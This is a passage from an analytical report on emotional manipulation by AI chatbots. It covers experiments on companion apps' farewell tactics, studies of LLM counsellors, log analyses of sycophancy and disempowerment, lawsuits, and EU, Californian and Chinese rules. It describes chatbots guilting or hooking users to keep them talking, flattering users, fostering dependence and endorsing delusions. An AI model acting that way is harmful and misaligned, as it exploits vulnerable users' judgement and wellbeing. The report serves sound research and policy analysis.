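The researchers then tried five of the tactics on people. In one experiment, 1,161 participants each chatted for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion built on GPT-4, and then had to send a farewell. Jessie replied with either an ordinary goodbye or one of the tactics, and they could then leave or continue for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange from an imaginary app and rated, among other things, how likely they would be to stop using it.

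| Reply to the farewell | Further messages | Further seconds | Intention to stop using the app (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary or neutral goodbye | 0.2 | 16 | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.6 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabbing the user's arm | 1.6 | 63 | 74 |
| Pressing for an answer | 1.5 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 1.0 | 43 | 48 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.9 | 42 | 70 |

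All five tactics led to significantly more messages and more time. The widely repeated claim that they increase engagement "up to 14×" comes from the "one more thing" reply. That multiple is so large mainly because people hardly ever wrote anything after an ordinary goodbye; the absolute increase was three or four short messages and less than a minute and a half. The reply also almost requires an answer, since people have to ask to find out what the one more thing is.

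The researchers also told these people when to say goodbye, and someone with their own reason to leave would be harder to keep talking. But the effect doesn't depend on a long relationship. In another experiment, with 1,160 people, the "one more thing" reply worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen.

#### Why people stay

The tactics would be harder to call manipulative if people stayed because they were having fun, so the researchers asked how people had felt just after Jessie's reply. In the experiment that compared five minutes with fifteen, Jessie's promise of one more thing made people more curious (about 68 out of 100, compared with 51 without the promise) but didn't make them expect a more enjoyable conversation (about 57 either way).

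The researchers used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through something else, such as a feeling. Anger also helped explain why people sent more messages and wrote more words, but not why they stayed longer. Guilt and enjoyment explained none of these effects. These estimates are weaker evidence than the comparison of averages, because the researchers assigned the replies people received but did not control how they felt. Curiosity and enjoyment were also closely correlated (0.74), which makes it hard to separate their effects.

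Politeness may be an important part of the explanation, but it wasn't one of the feelings the researchers measured. In 250 conversations where people wrote back to one of the tactics, 43% of people replied politely, 31% continued out of curiosity and 15% objected. Three-quarters repeated that they were leaving. Some people reassured a pleading chatbot, and one person whose chatbot had grabbed their arm suggested talking again that evening.

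HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), a newer summary of the research, adds that curiosity is less likely to keep people in a conversation when they perceive a manipulative intent. This fits the hidden-influence account of manipulation, since the curiosity tactic is less effective when people recognize it. Anger, by contrast, can produce engagement even when people notice the pressure, because an objection such as "Are you threatening me?" still counts as engagement.

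#### What the tactics cost the company

Companies might drop these tactics if users punished them for it. In the experiment with the imaginary app, people who read the needy or coercive replies were much more inclined to stop using the app and to warn others about it. They were also more likely to think the company should be legally liable. The "one more thing" reply had no significant effect on any of these, although people rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye.

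So the tactic that kept people longest also seemed to do the company the least harm. These were reactions to one exchange with a fictional app, and people often keep using products they complain about. But if the pattern holds, customer pressure will remove the clumsy tactics and leave the effective one. In the Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’*, De Freitas advises companies to consider whether to keep using these tactics, or perhaps to use only some of them. A company that took the second suggestion and cared only about profit would probably keep the curiosity hooks.

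### Models as counsellors

People also ask general-purpose models to act as therapists. *How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice* (Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) reports an 18-month study in which seven trained peer counsellors from an online support platform wrote instructions meant to make models follow cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which helps people question unhelpful thoughts. The counsellors tested their instructions by playing the client in 110 sessions and discussed the results in 60 group meetings.

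Three licensed psychologists reviewed a different set of 27 sessions. The researchers had simulated these by taking public transcripts of real clients talking to human counsellors and having a model write a new reply to each client's message. This avoided exposing anyone in distress to an untested chatbot. But the clients' later messages were responses to the human counsellor, so they couldn't show whether the model's replies would have helped or upset the clients.

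The researchers used both sets of sessions to draw up a list of 15 ethical violations, such as lecturing clients, ignoring their culture and mishandling crises. False empathy and the reinforcement of harmful beliefs are the two most relevant to this report.

#### False empathy

The models often used phrases such as "I hear you" and "I understand". In one simulated session, a client whose mother had died said that she kept busy at work to avoid her feelings, and the model's reply included "Oh, dear friend. I see you." The practitioners called this deceptive empathy. They worried that it would encourage people to depend emotionally on the chatbot and think of it as a companion that cared about them.

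Their standard is very strict. They treated any reference the model made to itself as deceptive, on the grounds that it has no self. By that standard, "I can see why that hurt" would be deceptive even from a chatbot that reminds people it is a machine. No clients took part in the evaluation, so the study can't show whether such phrases mislead them. "Oh, dear friend" is harder to defend, because it claims a relationship that doesn't exist.

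#### Reinforced beliefs

One client felt her father wished she had never been born. The model replied that she had shared "a very significant pain" and described the burden she was carrying. All three psychologists thought the model had made things worse by supporting these thoughts instead of challenging them.

The example shows how difficult this is to judge. The model referred to "the feeling that your father might wish" she had not been born, without saying that he did feel that way. This is close to what Marsha Linehan recommends when a therapist reflects back what a client has said. But repeatedly reflecting a thought without questioning it could still strengthen it, and the psychologists could draw on the rest of the session. Like the model, though, they had only the client's side. One of them thought she was imagining things, which may have been right, but some parents do wish their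 child had not been born.

The same models could also be too cold. When a client wrote about feeling lonely and depressed, one model replied that it couldn't provide the help they needed and suggested talking to a professional or someone they trusted. It didn't give a crisis line. A psychologist pointed out that the client had been talking about rejection, and the model had responded by rejecting them again.

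#### How far the findings go

Brown University's *New study* (2025) overstates the evidence when it describes the research as showing that chatbots "systematically violate" ethical standards. The researchers' list of kinds of failure doesn't show how often each one occurs. The counsellors were also looking for problems so that they could improve their instructions, and although this is a good way to discover failures, it doesn't give a reliable estimate of how common they are.

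The 2025 framework also has no comparison group, so it can't show whether human peer counsellors would make fewer of these mistakes. Earlier work by the same group, *Therapy as an NLP Task* (2024), did compare models with human peers. It describes models over-validating harmful behaviour and continuing to offer support when clients mentioned self-harm or substance use, situations in which a counsellor should recognise the limits of their competence.

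The models in the 2025 study ranged from GPT-3 to Llama 3.2, so all are now old, and newer ones may do better. The study's most lasting finding may be that the counsellors' training let them spot bad replies and correct the model. Someone who has never had therapy may not recognise a bad reply.

### What developers find in their logs

Audits and simulations can't show how often something happens to real users. Developers have the records to find out, but nobody could read millions of private conversations, and users would object to anyone trying. So developers use language models or other classifiers to label the conversations, then publish the totals.

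In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, researchers from OpenAI and MIT searched more than 3 million conversations for signs of emotion in what people wrote. They also surveyed more than 4,000 users. They found that a small number of users produced a disproportionate share of the most emotional conversations.

An average rate can be misleading. If 1% of a service's conversations are highly emotional, every user might have one such conversation in a hundred, or one user in a hundred might have only emotional conversations. The second possibility is more worrying because those users may have come to depend on the chatbot. Developers should therefore report rates per person as well as per conversation.

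#### Anthropic's study of disempowerment

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed log analysis. The four researchers, two of them from Anthropic, used an automated tool called Clio to examine 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations to find out whether the chatbot was weakening people's control over their own lives. They define someone as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't really their own, or their actions don't fit their values.

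Suppose Maya, whose sister left her out of a party, asks Claude for help. Claude could distort her view of reality by confirming that her sister meant to hurt her. It could make a value judgement for her by calling the sister toxic and the relationship not worth keeping. Or it could write a message ending contact, which Maya could send without asking herself whether she meant it. The researchers found real examples of all three.

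Severe cases were rare. The most common, severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. About one in 300 conversations showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, or roughly 5,000 in a sample of this size. Rates were much higher when people discussed relationships, lifestyle or health than when they asked for technical help. An overall rate that includes requests for technical help therefore understates the risk for people who confide in a chatbot.

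The classifier looked for conversations with the potential to disempower someone, because a conversation seldom shows what the person did next. There was some evidence of actual harm. A few users sent messages that Claude had drafted, then came back and expressed regret, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". Others may have had regrets without mentioning them to the chatbot.

#### Approval and change over time

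Sharma and colleagues also looked at conversations that users had rated. Those with a moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. We would expect this if people like being agreed with or told what to do, and OpenAI believes this kind of feedback contributed to the sycophantic GPT-4o update. But few people rate their conversations, and those who do may be unusually pleased or annoyed.

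In the same data, such conversations became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The new models may have behaved differently, different people may have started leaving ratings, or users may have brought AI more personal problems because they had come to trust it more. The researchers don't claim to know which explanation is right. Giving the old and new models the same messages would help separate a change in the models from a change in the users.

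#### What the classifier can't see

A classifier's mistakes matter more when it is looking for something rare. The share of flagged conversations that really belong in the category is

ps / (ps + f(1 − p))

where p is the true rate, s is the share of real cases that the classifier catches, and f is the share of ordinary conversations that it flags by mistake. Suppose that one conversation in 1,000 is severe, and that a classifier catches 90% of these and wrongly flags just 0.1% of the rest. Only 47% of its flags would be correct, and the published rate would be nearly twice the true one. A classifier that missed most real cases could make the rate too low instead. A developer that publishes a rate for something this rare therefore needs to publish the classifier's error rates too.

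Even a classifier that applied its definitions perfectly would lack important facts. It can't tell whether Maya's sister was cruel, so it can't always tell whether agreeing with Maya distorts reality. It may also mistake role-play for real deference. In one pattern in *Who's in Charge?*, users called the chatbot "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions. Some may have surrendered their judgement to it, while others may have been acting out a fantasy they could stop at any time. The researchers acknowledge that adults sometimes choose relationships like this, and that deference isn't necessarily harmful.

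Labels of users' emotions are also limited because they come from third parties, not from asking the users, and third-party labels often differ from what writers report about themselves. The message "I'm fine, just tired of everything" contains few emotional cues for a classifier to find, even if the writer is in despair, while "I'm DYING" typed after a joke contains plenty. Log analyses are therefore better evidence of what people write to chatbots than of how they feel.

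Developers could reduce this problem by asking a random sample of users, with their consent, how they felt and whether they later regretted following the chatbot's advice. They could then check the classifier's labels against the answers. They could also let independent researchers run the same classifier on several companies' products. At present, each developer analyses its own logs, and privacy rules prevent outsiders from reading the conversations behind the totals.

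A comparison group would also be useful. Friends, too, call each other's partners narcissists and help write break-up messages. Without knowing how often they do so, we can't tell whether asking a chatbot makes people less independent than asking a friend would.

### Lawsuits and case reports

The most serious accusations come from individual cases. De Freitas and colleagues mention legal disputes involving Character.ai and Chai, and cite a news report about a mother who believes a chatbot is responsible for her son's suicide. An article from the University of Cambridge's Bennett School (2025) uses the case of a 14-year-old boy to illustrate how attachment to a chatbot can leave someone vulnerable. IFLScience mentions a lawsuit alleging that OpenAI relaxed its rules on conversations about suicide before two children died.

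These are allegations from complaints, which present one side's account and often quote the most alarming parts of a long conversation. The full chat record can document what the chatbot wrote, and a company's internal records can document whether it changed its rules and why. A court can determine whether the chatbot contributed to a death only after weighing evidence from both sides. A judge who allows a lawsuit to go ahead has usually decided only that the allegations would support a legal claim if true. If the parties settle, the court does not decide whether the chatbot contributed to the death.

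Reports of delusions also leave the cause uncertain. Sharma and colleagues found conversations in which an assistant endorsed elaborate stories of persecution, with replies such as "CONFIRMED". They also found users who had adopted and acted on conspiracy theories that the chatbot supported. This is better evidence than a news story because the researchers could examine what the chatbot contributed. But a user may already have been ill beforehand, and a record of one chat may not show when the belief began.

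With so many users, some cases are also likely to be coincidental. Sharma and colleagues cite a figure of more than 800 million weekly users for ChatGPT alone. If 20 in every 100,000 people develop psychosis for the first time each year, about 160,000 of those users would do so even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone, and many of them would have talked to it about their fears. A list of people who developed psychosis after using a chatbot therefore can't show that chatbots cause it.

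The cases still deserve attention, even if they are few or hard to interpret. Doctors often discover a drug's rare side effects through individual reports, and a trial with a thousand healthy adults could easily miss a harm that affects one vulnerable person in 50,000. Researchers could use individual reports about chatbots to decide what to look for, then compare people who became seriously ill with similar people who didn't, using medical records and full chat histories that the participants agree to share. They would need to match the two groups on earlier mental health, since people in crisis may talk to chatbots more.

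Some of these cases may not involve manipulation. In earlier research, De Freitas and other colleagues found that a small percentage of companion app users disclose a mental health crisis, and that the chatbots' replies are often inadequate or potentially harmful. A chatbot that changes the subject when someone mentions suicide has failed that person without exploiting their judgement, and the company may still be to blame.

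## How laws and developers draw the line

The European Union, China and California all have rules that apply to emotional chatbots, and developers have their own standards. These rules and standards set different limits, partly because some harms are much easier to prove than others.

### Inferring emotions from text

The EU's AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers people's emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as their face, voice or movements. The Act bans these systems in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons, and classifies them as high-risk elsewhere.

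A chatbot that infers sadness from typed words uses no biometric data, so it seems to fall outside the definition. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) support this reading. The ban doesn't mention biometric data, but the Commission applies the same limit to it for consistency. As an example of a system outside the ban, the Commission describes one that infers emotions from written text to determine the tone of an article. Inferring a person's feelings from a private message is a different task, but the Commission's reason, that text content isn't biometric, applies to both. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

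The way someone types does count as biometric. An employer's software could therefore look for anger in the wording of staff messages without breaching this ban, but not in their typing rhythm. A voice assistant that infers sadness from a speaker's tone when they say "I'm fine, just tired of everything" is an emotion recognition system. It would not be one if it inferred only tiredness, because the Act treats fatigue as a physical state.

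This distinction is hard to defend on grounds of accuracy. The Act's stated reasons for caution are that emotion recognition is unreliable and that people express emotions differently across cultures and situations. Both problems also apply to text, and models' readings often differ from writers' own accounts of what they felt. A better defence is that people control their words more than their voice or face, though this is less convincing when a model infers something the writer chose to leave out.

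To prove a breach, a regulator needs to know what data the system uses, what the system is for and where it operates. Nobody has to show that the system's inferences are correct, so the rule can work without a valid test of emotion recognition.

### The European ban on manipulation

The Act's ban on manipulation isn't limited to biometric data, so it can apply to a text chatbot. All four of these conditions must hold:

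1. Someone puts the system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. As a result, people make a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made.
4. This causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

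Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission says the Act's prohibitions should be interpreted narrowly because the penalties are severe.

The Commission's account of manipulative techniques avoids two problems that trouble philosophers. Manipulation is usually hidden, but the ban also covers influence that people notice and can't resist. The ban also doesn't require anyone to intend the manipulation, because a system may learn to manipulate people from its training data or from human feedback. However, if the manipulation is incidental and the provider has taken appropriate precautions, the Commission doesn't consider the technique purposeful.

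The fourth condition rules out most cases. When judging whether harm is significant, authorities should consider how severe it is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and whether it lasts. The Commission gives two companion apps as examples. The first uses emotional cues that make people dependent on it, potentially leading to suicidal behaviour. The second is also designed to seem human and makes people more engaged, but it uses no other manipulative practices likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependence. The ban could apply to the first app but not the second, even though a new user might not be able to tell them apart.

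A regulator would therefore need evidence of the technique, its effect on people's decisions, the harm, and the links between them. The audit of companion apps' replies to farewells is good evidence of a technique, but the most effective technique kept people talking for less than a minute and a half longer. Lawsuits allege much more serious harm, but its cause is disputed. No single study of a companion app seems to have established all of these elements and the links between them.

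The best test would give randomly chosen users a version of the app without the technique, then follow everyone for months. Even then, rare harms would be hard to detect. Suppose that one user in 50,000 suffers a serious crisis each year and that the technique doubles the risk. With 100,000 people in each group, we would expect two cases a year without the technique and four with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

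The law requires only a plausible causal link, and authorities can act before the harm has happened. But a provider isn't responsible for harm from outside causes it couldn't foresee or control. The Commission's example is a user who becomes depressed because of events in their own life. Many people who confide in a companion app are going through similar events, so companies would probably use this defence often.

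A separate ban covers exploiting people's vulnerabilities, but only those due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The Commission says loneliness isn't one of these because anyone can experience it. The ban therefore protects a lonely 15-year-old because of their age, while a lonely 40-year-old usually has to rely on the general ban.

EU consumer law may be more useful against milder tactics, because it doesn't require significant harm. It prohibits misleading or aggressive practices that are likely to lead an average consumer to make a commercial decision they otherwise wouldn't. A chatbot that pleaded with someone not to cancel their subscription would be a more obvious target than one that kept them chatting for another minute.

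### Disclosure and crisis response

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has also required providers to make sure people know when they are interacting with an AI system, unless it is obvious. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), one prominent notice will usually be enough, but periodic reminders are likely to be necessary where people may become attached to the system, as with AI companions, or may be in emotional distress. A chatbot must also tell anyone who asks that it is an AI.

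California's SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2025), is more specific. It defines a companion chatbot as a system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over several interactions. It excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service. Because the definition depends on what a system can do, it may cover general-purpose chatbots as well as apps sold as companions.

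Operators have these main duties:

| Who is protected | What the operator must do |
|---|---|
| Anyone whom the chatbot could mislead | Give a clear notice that it isn't human, if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was |
| All users | Maintain and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and refer users to crisis services if they express suicidal thoughts or self-harm |
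| Users the operator knows are minors | Disclose that they are talking to AI, and at least every three hours remind them of this and tell them to take a break |

Most of the requirements took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims. People injured by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. A missing notice or protocol is easy to prove, but a plaintiff must also show that the violation caused an injury.

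The California Legislature's analysis of *SB 243* (2025) says the bill seeks to address "emotional manipulation risks". But the law doesn't define manipulation and has no rule on emotional dependence. The closest it comes to one is the reminder for minors to take a break. A companion app could tell an adult, "Please don't leave, I need you!" and still comply with the law.

Notices may do little to prevent manipulation. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, labelling a reply as AI-written didn't significantly reduce its influence.

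Whether the crisis rule requires a referral depends on what the user expresses. Someone who writes "I'm fine, just tired of everything" may be suicidal, but an operator could reasonably argue that the message was too unclear to require one. The law requires operators to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation" but doesn't name any.

From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they made. That number won't show how accurately they identify users at risk. Suppose two services each report 1,000 referrals. One might have correctly identified 1,000 of the 1,100 users at risk, while the other found 200 of 2,000 and made 800 referrals by mistake. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to compare the systems' decisions with what users themselves report, including users the systems didn't flag.

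### China's rules on emotional interaction

China regulates AI services by the kind of relationship they offer. Five government departments issued the Interim Measures for anthropomorphic (human-like) AI services in April 2026, and the measures took effect on 15 July. According to the translation in City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), they cover services for the public in China that imitate a person's personality, way of thinking and style of communication in continuing emotional interaction. They apply whether or not a service uses biometric data, so they include AI companions that only exchange text.

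In *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, 段, 王 and colleagues (2026) describe the Measures as the first Chinese rules to treat "anthropomorphic inducement" as the central risk. The phrase roughly means that a system can influence people by seeming human. Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) lists emotional dependence among the growing risks of these services.

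The draft rules regulators published in December 2025 would have required providers to warn users against excessive use and to intervene when users showed signs of addiction, according to LexisNexis' *China issues drafts rules to regulate AI with human-like interaction*. A regulator can easily check whether an app displays a warning, but recognising addiction is much harder. Time spent is a poor measure, because someone may use a chatbot for hours to practise a language. Better signs would be failed attempts to cut down, or no longer seeing friends because of the chatbot, but a provider would usually have to ask users about these.

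董 and 汪 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, argue that the final Measures need clearer definitions and use too simple a criterion to identify vulnerable groups. They propose considering people's mental state and requiring a risk assessment in advance. The first proposal makes sense, since an adult in crisis may need more protection than a contented teenager. But a provider would have to identify who is in crisis. If it used a model to do this from users' messages, the protection would depend on an ability that researchers haven't yet shown to be reliable.

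### What developers ask of their own models

Developers can set stricter standards than the law because they can correct a model's behaviour without first proving that it hurt anyone. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec the company's formal framework for how its models should behave. In February 2025, The Decoder reported that a new version of the spec aimed to make models act like a "firm sounding board" instead of offering praise.

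Two months later, OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o update without requiring a sycophancy test. A written standard has little effect unless the developer tests whether its models meet it.

Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes OpenAI's later explanation, which lists emotional over-reliance among the safety concerns that sycophancy can raise. Sycophancy and over-reliance need separate tests, because a chatbot could firmly disagree with someone about their family and still encourage them to depend on it for company.

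Anthropic used an automatic classifier to measure sycophancy in real conversations with Claude, according to its post *How people ask Claude for personal guidance*, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted in May 2026. The classifier assessed whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit, and spoke frankly regardless of what the person wanted to hear. It found sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people asked for guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

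The rate for relationships matters most here, but the classifier, like the chatbot, has only the user's side of the story. In spiritual conversations, it may be even less clear what a frank answer would be.

The rates also depend on how often the classifier makes mistakes. If it catches a share s of sycophantic conversations and wrongly flags a share f of the others, we can estimate the true rate as

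(reported rate − f) / (s − f)

Suppose the classifier catches 90% of sycophantic cases and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. The true overall rate would then be about 5%, roughly half the reported 9%, while the rate for relationships would be about 24%, almost unchanged. The finding that Claude is more sycophantic about relationships is therefore more reliable than the overall figure, provided the classifier is about equally accurate across subjects.

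None of the four criteria measures whether Claude acknowledged the person's feelings, so a cold reply could pass. That would be a problem if a developer used this measure alone to improve a model. Pulipaka and colleagues found that telling models to put accuracy first reduced sycophancy but often made them worse at validating people. The criteria also don't cover reliance or attempts to keep someone talking.

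### Four replies under two rules

Anthropic's criteria and the EU's ban on manipulation lead to different conclusions about the four replies to Maya, who wants to cut off her sister for leaving her out of a party.

| Reply | EU ban on manipulation | Anthropic's sycophancy criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Hurt: it must hurt to be left out | Allowed | Passes, unless Maya asked for an opinion and the chatbot avoided giving one |
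| Blame: her sister wanted to hurt her | Probably allowed as a single mistake; banned if part of a deceptive technique likely to cause significant harm | Fails, because it accepts Maya's side without questioning it |
| Applause: cutting her off is strong | Probably allowed, for lack of a prohibited technique or significant harm | Fails if the praise goes beyond what the plan deserves |
| Only me: nobody else understands her | Probably allowed once; could be banned as part of a pattern that makes people dependent and is likely to cause significant harm | Unclear, because no criterion covers dependence or isolation |

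Anthropic's criteria are stricter about the blame and applause replies because they don't require harm. This difference is reasonable, since fining a company 7% of its turnover because a chatbot praised a bad plan would be disproportionate, but a developer should still want to know how often this happens. The EU ban could handle the only-me reply better because it covers dependence that builds up over months. It also covers harm to other people, so a regulator could consider what happened to Maya's sister, which a test of sycophancy would not measure.

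California's law wouldn't prohibit any of the four. An operator that has published its crisis protocol could let its chatbot send Maya the only-me reply every night if she is an adult, knows she is talking to a machine and hasn't mentioned suicide or self-harm.
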